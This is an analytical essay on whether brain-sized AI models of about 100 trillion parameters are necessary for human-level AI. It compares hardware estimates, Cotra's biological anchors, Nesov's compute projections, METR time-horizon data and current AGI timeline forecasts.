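Comparing the brain's synapses with active parameters instead of total parameters gives a later date. In Nesov's projection, the 2031 model has 1,400 trillion total parameters but only 48 trillion active ones. In his method, active parameters grow with the 0.75th power of compute when data is scarce, so reaching 100 trillion would take about 2.7 times the compute of the 2031 run. His projected compute grows by an average of 2.2x a year from 2028 to 2031. If that continued, a model would reach 100 trillion active parameters in 2032 or 2033.

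A dense model could reach 100 trillion parameters slightly sooner. With scarce data, training one would take about 3.3 × 10^29 FLOP at the 40 tokens per parameter that Nesov uses for dense models, or 2.6 × 10^29 at the Chinchilla ratio of 20. He expects a budget of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2031, so at the same growth rate either run would fit within the 2032 budget. But a company with that much compute could train a better sparse model, so it would have little reason to build the dense one.

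The simple trend gives a later date. If the largest current models have 8 to 10 trillion parameters and 8x sparsity, they use 1 to 1.25 trillion parameters per token. If that number grows 1.6x to 1.75x a year, it would reach 100 trillion between 2034 and 2036. If the largest models are as sparse as MAI-Base-2, they use far fewer parameters per token, and the date would be later still.

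## What brain size implies about ability

The fifth premise is that a trained brain-sized model would perform at or near the human level. Size can't guarantee this, because a network's abilities also depend on its training methods and data. Models with perhaps a tenth as many parameters already do some skilled work, so a model doesn't have to be brain-sized to do it. It is harder to say whether a brain-sized model would learn from fewer examples than current models do. Model sizes here are total parameter counts unless marked as active.

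### Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware comparisons

The oldest argument for a link between brain size and ability compares computing speeds, not parameters. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started with the retina because vision programs already did much of the same work. The retina checks a million points for edges and movement about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10^13, which was scaled up from the retina by number of neurons.

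Moravec could point to programs becoming more capable as computers got faster. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* reports that a vision program could track a white line with a million instructions per second and follow a road with 100 million. Robots had about a million instructions per second until around 1990 and began to drive long distances at speed only after that number rose.

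The same paper predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in 2005, using a more cautious figure of 10^16 operations per second. An H100, which rented for $3.50 an hour in 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Instructions and FLOP aren't quite equivalent, but one H100 exceeds Moravec's figure for a brain and ten reach Kurzweil's.

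The hardware prediction was therefore about right. But ten H100s can only match a person's intelligence if someone has trained a suitable model to run on them. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying how the brain works. The comparison gives a rough idea of when human-level AI becomes possible, but not of how much work remains after that.

### Cannell's model

Cannell includes training in the comparison. In a 2022 analysis, he proposed that the ability of a brain or a network is roughly proportional to the computation it has performed while learning:

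ability ∝ operations per step × number of training steps

This assumes a reasonably efficient design and enough storage capacity for the amount of data the system learns from. He tested the idea on 17 examples, including animals, parts of brains and well-known AI systems. The table gives five of them.

| System | Computation while learning, operations | Storage capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 |
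| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 |

The human figure assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^16 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years. Cannell also included the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They performed 5 × 10^28 operations, far more than any brain, but learned nothing because they had no capacity to store learned information.

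The ranking of the animals is hard to dispute, but placing AI systems in it is much more subjective, because a Go program and a lizard have almost no tasks in common. Cannell acknowledged this and relied more on comparisons with parts of the brain. He cited brain-imaging studies in which language models and the language areas of the cortex had learned similar features.

Developers have since passed Cannell's estimate of human training compute. GPT-4's rumored training compute was twice that estimate, and Grok 4's was about 50 times as high. If ability depended only on training compute, GPT-4 would have matched a person in 2023. Cannell claimed only that too little compute rules out human-level ability, and that when there is plenty, compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. If so, the obstacle now is probably something else, such as algorithms, data or storage capacity.

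A brain-sized model could make a difference through its capacity. Cannell counts 16 bits per parameter for GPT-3, which would give a model with 10 trillion parameters about a sixth of a person's capacity and one with 100 trillion more than a person's. But if a parameter stores only the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured, even the brain-sized model, with 100 trillion parameters, has only about a third of a person's capacity. Cannell's model therefore supports a link between size and ability, but the size needed could be several times larger than his 16-bit count implies.

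### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed attempt to use the brain to estimate what a training run would require. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as a single model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She used several facts about biology as reference points, or "anchors", to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.

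Her main estimates start from the brain's speed. She took 10^15 FLOP per second as her central figure and assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much, or 10^16.

Next, she used computing speed to estimate the number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She thought it would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to keep up with a person, since people speak a few words per second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Developers have reason to keep the number down, because models with fewer parameters need less data, so she settled on about 3 × 10^14, three times as many as a brain-sized model has.

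She then estimated the data from the parameters:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's speed, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of data points. In one example she set K at 1,700, which gives about 650 trillion data points for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters.

H, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience each data point has to contain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts text, that feedback comes after every token, but for one learning to run a company it might take years. Training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP (10^16 × 650 trillion) if H is one second, and about 30 million times as much if H is a year.

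Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does, and she doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. Training would instead have to produce a model with its own better way of learning, as evolution had done with animals. Evolution's feedback took a generation to arrive, which suggested a horizon of months or years. The horizon could be shorter, though, because human teachers can reward good steps immediately, and skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

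The table gives her median for each anchor and the probability she assigned to it. The medians allow for uncertainty in every term, so they don't exactly match the calculation above.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute, FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain up to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like speed and size, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
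| Genome | Brain-like speed, one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed and size, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like speed and size, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

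A brain-sized model would take between 1.6 × 10^28 and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train with unlimited data. With 2020 methods, that much compute meets only the requirement set by the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought was unlikely to be right. Her framework therefore gives no reason to expect human-level ability from brain size alone. In her estimates, parameter count matters mainly because it determines how much training a model needs.

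### How Cotra's estimates have held up

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (early 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast. He found that she had been right about the most controversial part, that AI would improve mainly because companies trained with more compute. She had also come close on how much they would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper.

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Alexander cites an analysis by John Crox, based on Epoch AI data, in which it improved by 200% a year, meaning it tripled. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of how little compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.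 Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

If training has become three times as efficient every year since 2020, her 2020 compute estimates should be divided by about 730. The short-horizon median falls from 10^31 to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly less than a brain-sized model with 30x sparsity would take. The medium-horizon median falls to 4 × 10^31 FLOP, still more than 30 times what the dense version would take. This correction is crude, because sparsity is one of the improvements since 2020, so the first comparison partly counts it twice, and because nobody has measured algorithmic progress with this much compute.

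Much then depends on which horizon is right. Alexander rules out the shortest one because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and they are not AGI. He also doubts that the horizon needs to be years, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. But Cotra's H concerns how long training has to wait for feedback, not how long a task the finished model can do. Today's models learned first by predicting single tokens and then from attempts that take minutes or hours, yet they can complete some tasks that take people a day or more. This is evidence that training with quick feedback can teach longer tasks than she had assumed. She later gave the potential of short-horizon training as one reason for expecting transformative AI sooner than she had first forecast (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

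Her calculation may also underestimate the training data by a factor of three. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, her central model would need 6,000 trillion tokens. She assumes 650 trillion data points of one second each, which is only about 2,000 trillion tokens if a person reads three tokens a second.

In a comment Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questions Cotra's allowance for how much less efficient a machine would be than a brain. Cotra based it partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that such comparisons would have given nearly the same allowance 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning.

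### Brain-sized networks without human ability

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) makes a simpler argument that brain size is enough. It starts from Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP for one second of brain activity. A network that performs about 10 FLOP per parameter on each pass would need 10^12 to 10^16 parameters to match that in one pass. The estimate doubles this because developers stop training before a model is as good as it could be. A model with 2 trillion to 20,000 trillion parameters should then match anything a person can do within a second, and it could chain such steps together for longer thoughts. The estimate is an upper bound, and its author expected much smaller models to be enough for many tasks.

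The argument establishes that a network of roughly this size could do as much computation as a brain, but not that training would find the right settings for its parameters. Before training, a network with 100 trillion parameters has random settings and predicts the next word no better than chance. CerebroSim's 100 trillion random synapses were no more intelligent than such a network, and Persia's brain-sized recommender was mostly a lookup table.

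Animals are a fairer test, because their brains have had a lifetime of training. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. But most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, where the typical neuron has only a few synapses, and its cortex has about a third as many neurons as a person's. Cannell therefore thinks elephants probably have fewer synapses than people. This makes elephants a good argument against using neuron counts to predict ability, but not against using synapse counts.

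The long-finned pilot whale is a harder case for the view that brain size is sufficient for ability. It has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number by Cannell's figures, and may have more synapses than a person. Cannell attributes its lower ability to faster maturation, which leaves less time to learn, and to life in the open ocean, which offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools. If he is right, brains of similar size can differ greatly in ability because of how long they learn and what they learn from.

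He gives a similar explanation for why humans differ so much from other primates. He sees humans as having an ordinary primate brain, made larger, and a longer childhood. Language then let each person learn from what earlier generations had discovered, while every other animal has to start almost from nothing. Language models also learn from those discoveries. This could help a brain-sized model, but smaller models have the same advantage.

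### Steps beyond size

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who quoted Cerebras's cost estimate, argue that many other things would have to go right. In 2023 they put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. By this they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed on a large scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached the figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded:

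- Researchers invent the necessary algorithms: 60%
- They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people: 40%
- Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person: 16%
- Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers: 60%
- They greatly expand the production of chips and power: 46%
- Regulation doesn't stop progress: 70%
- AI itself doesn't cause a delay: 90%
- Wars don't stop progress: 70%
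- Pandemics don't: 90%
- Severe depressions don't: 95%

Only the first two steps concern what a model can do. Their combined probability is 24%, which the other eight reduce to 0.4%. Those eight affect whether AI transforms the economy by a given date, but a model could do intellectual work at a human level without cheap robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish the AGI they forecast from AGI that is superhuman but too expensive to use widely.

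The lowest number in the list depends on how much computation a brain does. They estimate 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess, though they allow that AGI might need far less or far more. If they had centered their estimate on Carlsmith's figure, cost would be much less of an obstacle.

They anticipated the objection that multiplying many probabilities always gives a small result. They replied that their steps allow for many routes to AGI, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. This assumption raises some of the probabilities, such as the one for expanding chip production, and lowers others, because they expect AGI to make war and restrictive regulation more likely. Even so, their second step shows a gap in the case for brain size. People learn many skills through years of trial and error. If an AI system has to do the same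 at real-world speed, more parameters will shorten its training only if they let it learn from fewer attempts.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raises the more basic objection that language models have the wrong design for human-level intelligence. He argues that learning to predict text doesn't give them a good enough understanding of the physical world or a reliable way to plan by imagining the results of their actions. He favors systems that learn from video and similar data, and that predict what will happen in abstract terms instead of filling in every detail. If LeCun is right, a brain-sized language model could write and program better than today's models and still understand the physical world less well than a cat does.

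Language models' progress on long software tasks is evidence against the broad form of this view, since such tasks take a good deal of planning. It is weaker evidence against his point about the physical world, because a programmer's work consists almost entirely of text and a model can run its code to see what happens. Success at programming doesn't show that the same design will learn to repair a car.

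### What smaller models can do

Showing that brain size is unnecessary would require a smaller model that matches a person at nearly everything. Nobody has built one, but models far below brain size already match or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed to require a human brain.

One of them is general knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton pointed out in 2023 that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that their training algorithm might be better than the brain's at packing information into few connections. Byrnes's estimate that an adult's knowledge would fit into roughly 280 billion parameters also implies that storing what a person knows doesn't take a brain-sized model.

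Hinton's comparison is less informative about learning, though. GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than any person could read. The brain is in the opposite situation, with an enormous number of connections and relatively little experience to train them on. A learning method that works well in one situation may not be best in the other.

Performance on long tasks is better evidence of a model's ability than knowledge is. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tests can measure reliably. Outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos models at 8 to 10 trillion parameters,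 about a tenth of brain size.

Models can manage much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), models' time horizon on large, easy-to-check software engineering (SWE) tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's tests. The post's author had expected a factor of about four, and thinks one well above 100 is plausible. Applied to a 16-hour horizon, a factor of 20 would give 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Redwood Research also expects models that are useful for AI research to speed up AI progress.

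Under Cotra's framework, a network with fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses shouldn't be this useful. She wrote in 2020 that it implied the models of the time were somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. A mouse's brain has about a trillion synapses, so a model with 10 trillion parameters would be ten times that size. Nobody would expect an animal with a brain that large to complete two days of a programmer's work. The comparison with animals seems to stop predicting ability once a network learns from human text.

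The same measurements also show where current models fall short. A 50% success rate is far below what an employer would accept from a programmer working alone. Models do much better on easily checked tasks than on METR's broader set, which suggests that they depend heavily on being able to test their work. Much of what people do has no such test, including deciding which project is worth starting.

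### Whether size would fix slow learning

Someone who believes that brain size is necessary can accept all of this and reply that a larger model would fix the remaining weaknesses. The clearest candidate is difficulty learning from few examples, where models lag behind people in both games and language. Cotra cites AlphaStar, a program that trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, while professional players usually train for a few years. Gwern's theory that the brain learns efficiently because it has so many spare parameters would explain the difference.

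Cotra suggested that researchers had had little success in training models that learn new skills quickly because the models might have been too small or their training tasks too short. But the size she thought necessary in her own example was far below that of a human brain. She estimated that a model would need at least 3 billion parameters to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, and that training it on hour-long episodes would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. She chose a size between the brains of a bee and a mouse because mice can learn fairly complicated behavior.

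Developers passed 3 billion parameters years ago. GPT-4's rumored training compute also equals her estimate, although OpenAI spent most of it on predicting text, which gives feedback after every token. By her figures, the more likely explanation for slow learning is that developers have trained models on the wrong kind of task, and a model with 100 trillion parameters trained the same way would have the same problem.

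Small animals also provide evidence that learning from limited experience doesn't require a human-sized brain. Cannell estimates that a honey bee has about a billion synapses, a hundred-thousandth as many as a person, yet bees can learn tasks that their ancestors never faced.

Someone who thinks brain size matters could answer that a bee's learning is narrow and that evolution prepared it for much of what it meets. Cotra makes a similar point about babies, who may be born with a rough understanding of faces, objects and the structure of language. On this view, a large brain allows people to learn quickly about anything, including subjects evolution could not have prepared them for.

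However, the size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have built in. The genome contains about 750 megabytes, far too little to set the strength of each of 100 trillion synapses, so people must inherit mostly a compact set of rules for growing a brain and learning from experience. If those rules explain human efficiency, developers could in principle find something equivalent and use it in a model of any size. Cotra doubted that they could do so quickly, because they would have to discover how a short genome produces a capable brain or invent a substitute that works as well.

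Existing models can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. GPT-3 was already good at this, but Cotra noted that it mostly did tasks a person would have understood from the description alone. The useful test of a larger model would be whether it can learn something new from a few examples, and whether this skill improves faster with size than its general ability does. A brain-sized model might learn like a person, but until developers report such a result, there is little direct support for this claim.

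### What larger models are expected to add

Even if brain size has no special significance, a larger model should be better than a smaller one. Nesov projects a 2028 model with 240 trillion parameters that takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP to train, about 15 times his estimate for Mythos 5. He expects the increase in sparsity from 8x to 30x to make each FLOP worth about twice as much, which brings the improvement over Mythos 5 to 30x. He lowers this to about 20x because the model would be short of training data.

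To translate this into ability, Nesov compared Mythos 5 with an older model about 20 times below it, the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. He thinks OpenAI later developed that model into GPT-5.1, which he considers about as capable as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. The 2028 model should then exceed Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 exceeds Sonnet 4.5. He expects his 2031 model, with 1,400 trillion parameters, to bring a further improvement about two thirds as large.

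This comparison depends on several guesses about which models share the same pretraining and how much compute they used. It is also meant to exclude differences in reinforcement learning, which are hard to separate from the effect of size. Still, it is a better guide to what to expect than the number of synapses in a brain. The step would be large, but Nesov's estimate contains no sudden change when a model passes 100 trillion parameters.

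A brain-sized model could fall well short of this improvement or go well beyond it. With 30x sparsity and scarce data, training one would take about five times the compute Nesov assigns to Mythos 5. Doubling that to account for the higher sparsity gives about 10x, or roughly three quarters of his 20x step on a logarithmic scale, before any reduction for the shortage of data. A dense version with unlimited data would take more than 900 times the compute of Mythos 5. It would lose the benefit of sparsity, which he puts at 3x for an 8x-sparse model, leaving an improvement of about 300x, or nearly two steps. By this method, the dense model would improve on Mythos 5 more than twice as much as the sparse one, even though both have the same number of parameters.

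Toby Ord doubts that such increases are worth as much as they used to be. He accepts that prediction error may keep falling as models grow, as the scaling laws imply. But writing almost three years after GPT-4's release, he argues that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now brings smaller practical benefits. One possible reason is that developers have already used the best text, such as books, and are left with material like Reddit comments. He also thinks that growth in training compute for the leading models has slowed from more than 10x a year to less than 3x, close to the rate in Nesov's projection. Given both changes, he estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4.

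OpenAI's disappointment with GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, supported Ord's view at the time. The company's next major model, GPT-5, probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). That was some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining.

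Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 have since weakened this case. If the outside estimates are right, companies have returned to larger models and found them worth selling. OpenAI's chart also shows a large fall in prediction error after years of little change. But these models also had newer reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size. Nesov and Ord could both be right if larger pretrained models are valuable mainly because reinforcement learning improves them more than smaller ones. GPT-4.5 would then have disappointed partly because OpenAI released it without the reasoning training that might have made its size more useful, and a brain-sized model without such training could disappoint too.

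## Whether it would come in time to change AGI forecasts

The first brain-sized model could appear between 2028 and 2031. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before then, while others put AGI as late as about 2050. The model's arrival date matters only if AGI needs a model of about that size, and it matters most to forecasts that fall between 2028 and 2031 or just before.

### Current forecasts

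Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then AI research during 2027. One of the milestones the group forecasts on the way to AGI is the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives median dates for this milestone of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

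In November the group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI.

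A year earlier, the same group had moved its dates the other way. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) reported in January that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034, because progress had been slower than in *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. His date therefore moved by about two years in less than a year, which is most of the gap between the earliest and latest dates for a brain-sized model.

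In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, although OpenAI still intends people to supervise it.

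Broader groups of forecasters expect AGI later. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which also has to assemble a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May. The institute defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

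| Forecast | Milestone | Date | When a brain-sized model would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Later |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Later |
| OpenAI's target, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Probably later |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | About the same time or later |
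| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | About the same time |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | About the same time |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | Earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | Earlier |

All but the first of these predate METR's November report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to change its dates. The Metaculus and expert figures may have changed since then too.

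### Between training and release

After pretraining a model, developers still have to train it with reinforcement learning, test it and decide whether to sell it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. The oldest had been finished for more than three months.

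A similar wait could move the earliest date for a brain-sized model from 2028 to 2029. If a three-month pretraining run began after June 2028 and the developer needed another three months before release, customers would get the model in 2029. The 2030 and 2031 dates don't need this correction where they come from the trend in model sizes, because that trend is already measured between release dates.

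For forecasts of automated research, though, the release date matters less than the date when a company's own researchers can use the model. The Anthropic staff who reported the largest productivity gains were using an unreleased model.

### Three cases

**AGI comes from a smaller model.** If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the first superhuman AI researcher will probably have far fewer than 100 trillion parameters. Nesov projects about 30 trillion for the largest models of that year. Companies might train brain-sized models soon afterwards, perhaps with the AI's help, or might never need to. In either case, delaying a brain-sized model by a year would not change the date of AGI.

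If AGI needs a model of about brain size, the date of the first such model is the earliest possible date for AGI. A first brain-sized model in 2030 would rule out AGI in 2027. It would also make Metaculus's date for weakly general AI too early if that milestone needs a model of the same size, but it wouldn't affect the experts' date of 2050. AGI could come much later than the first brain-sized model, which might lack the right training. The earliest possible date would also be later if the relevant size is the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which probably won't reach 100 trillion until some time between 2032 and 2036.

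**AGI needs something else.** The missing part might be a better way of learning from few examples, or a design that models the physical world, as LeCun argues. A brain-sized model would be a better product than earlier models but wouldn't bring AGI much closer. AGI could come before or after it, depending on when someone finds the missing part.

### What forecasting methods assume about size

Most forecasts that extend a trend never mention the number of parameters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead give a simple example in their August update. They start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x for the automated coder:

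Growth needed: (20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.2 doublings

Time needed: 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Arrival: May 2028

If uplift minus one doubled every 3.6 months, which is roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date would be November 2027. Neither calculation shows how large the model has to be. If automated coding did require a brain-sized model, uplift would stop growing somewhere below 20x, and the formula would not predict this.

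The same is true of forecasts based on METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, says the recent pace suggests a median of three years to AGI. It also predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, but for a reason unrelated to the brain, which is that reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of spending on compute and can no longer grow so quickly.

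These methods fit best with AGI coming from a smaller model, because they give earlier dates than most estimates for a brain-sized model. But they don't assume that size is irrelevant, since the trends they extend include growth in model size.

The AI Futures Project's main model accounts for scale through "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A company can raise it by training a larger model or by finding a better method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) said they expected growth in training compute to slow, which would delay progress if AI did not speed up research. The same slowdown would delay a brain-sized model, so a forecaster who learned that a brain-sized model was late for this reason should expect AGI somewhat later too, even if they don't believe AGI requires a model that large.

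Cotra's biological anchors are the main exception. Most of them start from the brain, so they come closest to the case in which AGI needs a model about the size of the brain, although their final result is an amount of training compute.

Expert surveys don't settle whether a brain-sized model would come in time to change AGI forecasts, because people can give the same date for different reasons. Of two people who answer 2050, one may think that companies need decades to build enough hardware, and the other that nobody has yet found the right algorithm. News of a brain-sized model in 2029 should change the first person's answer much more than the second's. The median date in a survey doesn't show how many people hold each view.

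### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if brain size is unnecessary, but only a 5% chance if it is necessary. These numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works. The 30% already allows for the possibility that AGI needs something else. If she gives a 20% probability to brain size being necessary, her overall forecast is:

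0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

Each extra 10 percentage points of weight on necessity lowers the forecast by 2.5 points.

The 5% could be the product of a 25% chance that a brain-sized model will exist early enough in 2028 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to AGI by the end of the year. The 5% would rise to 20% if a company convinced her that it would have such a model in time, and fall to zero if she learned that nobody would have one before 2029. The last two columns show her forecast after each piece of news.

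| Probability that brain size is necessary | Chance of AGI by end of 2028 | If a brain-sized model will certainly exist in time | If it certainly will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 29% | 27% |
| 20% | 25% | 28% | 24% |
| 40% | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| 60% | 15% | 24% | 12% |
| 80% | 10% | 22% | 6% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 0% |

At a weight of 20%, even definite news about the model moves the forecast by only three points up or one point down. Few people can estimate the chance of AGI that precisely. At 60%, good news raises the forecast from 15% to 24%, which is twice the forecast after bad news. On these numbers, the model's date starts to matter at a weight of around 40%.

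The effect of a delay also depends on the forecast's deadline. A brain-sized model would probably exist by 2040 under any of the projections, so a delay from 2028 to 2031 would barely change the estimated chance of AGI by 2040, even for someone certain that brain size is necessary. That person would already give a very low chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The date of the first brain-sized model matters most for deadlines between 2028 and the early 2030s.

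### AI systems that speed up AI research

Faster research could lead to AGI before models reach brain size, or help companies build larger models sooner. The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

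Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. But the same conversion applied to METR's lower figure of 1.3x gives only 1.2x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Much of the case for moving AGI forecasts therefore depends on using the middle of a wide range.

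That middle figure warrants caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own warnings that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

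OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far short of a doubling, though the two figures cover different periods and models.

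METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. The company kept using more compute, but its methods improved faster than before. If that continues, models will reach any given level of ability with less compute than the old trend implied, and probably with fewer parameters. A smaller model could then reach a milestone that the old trend put at 100 trillion parameters.

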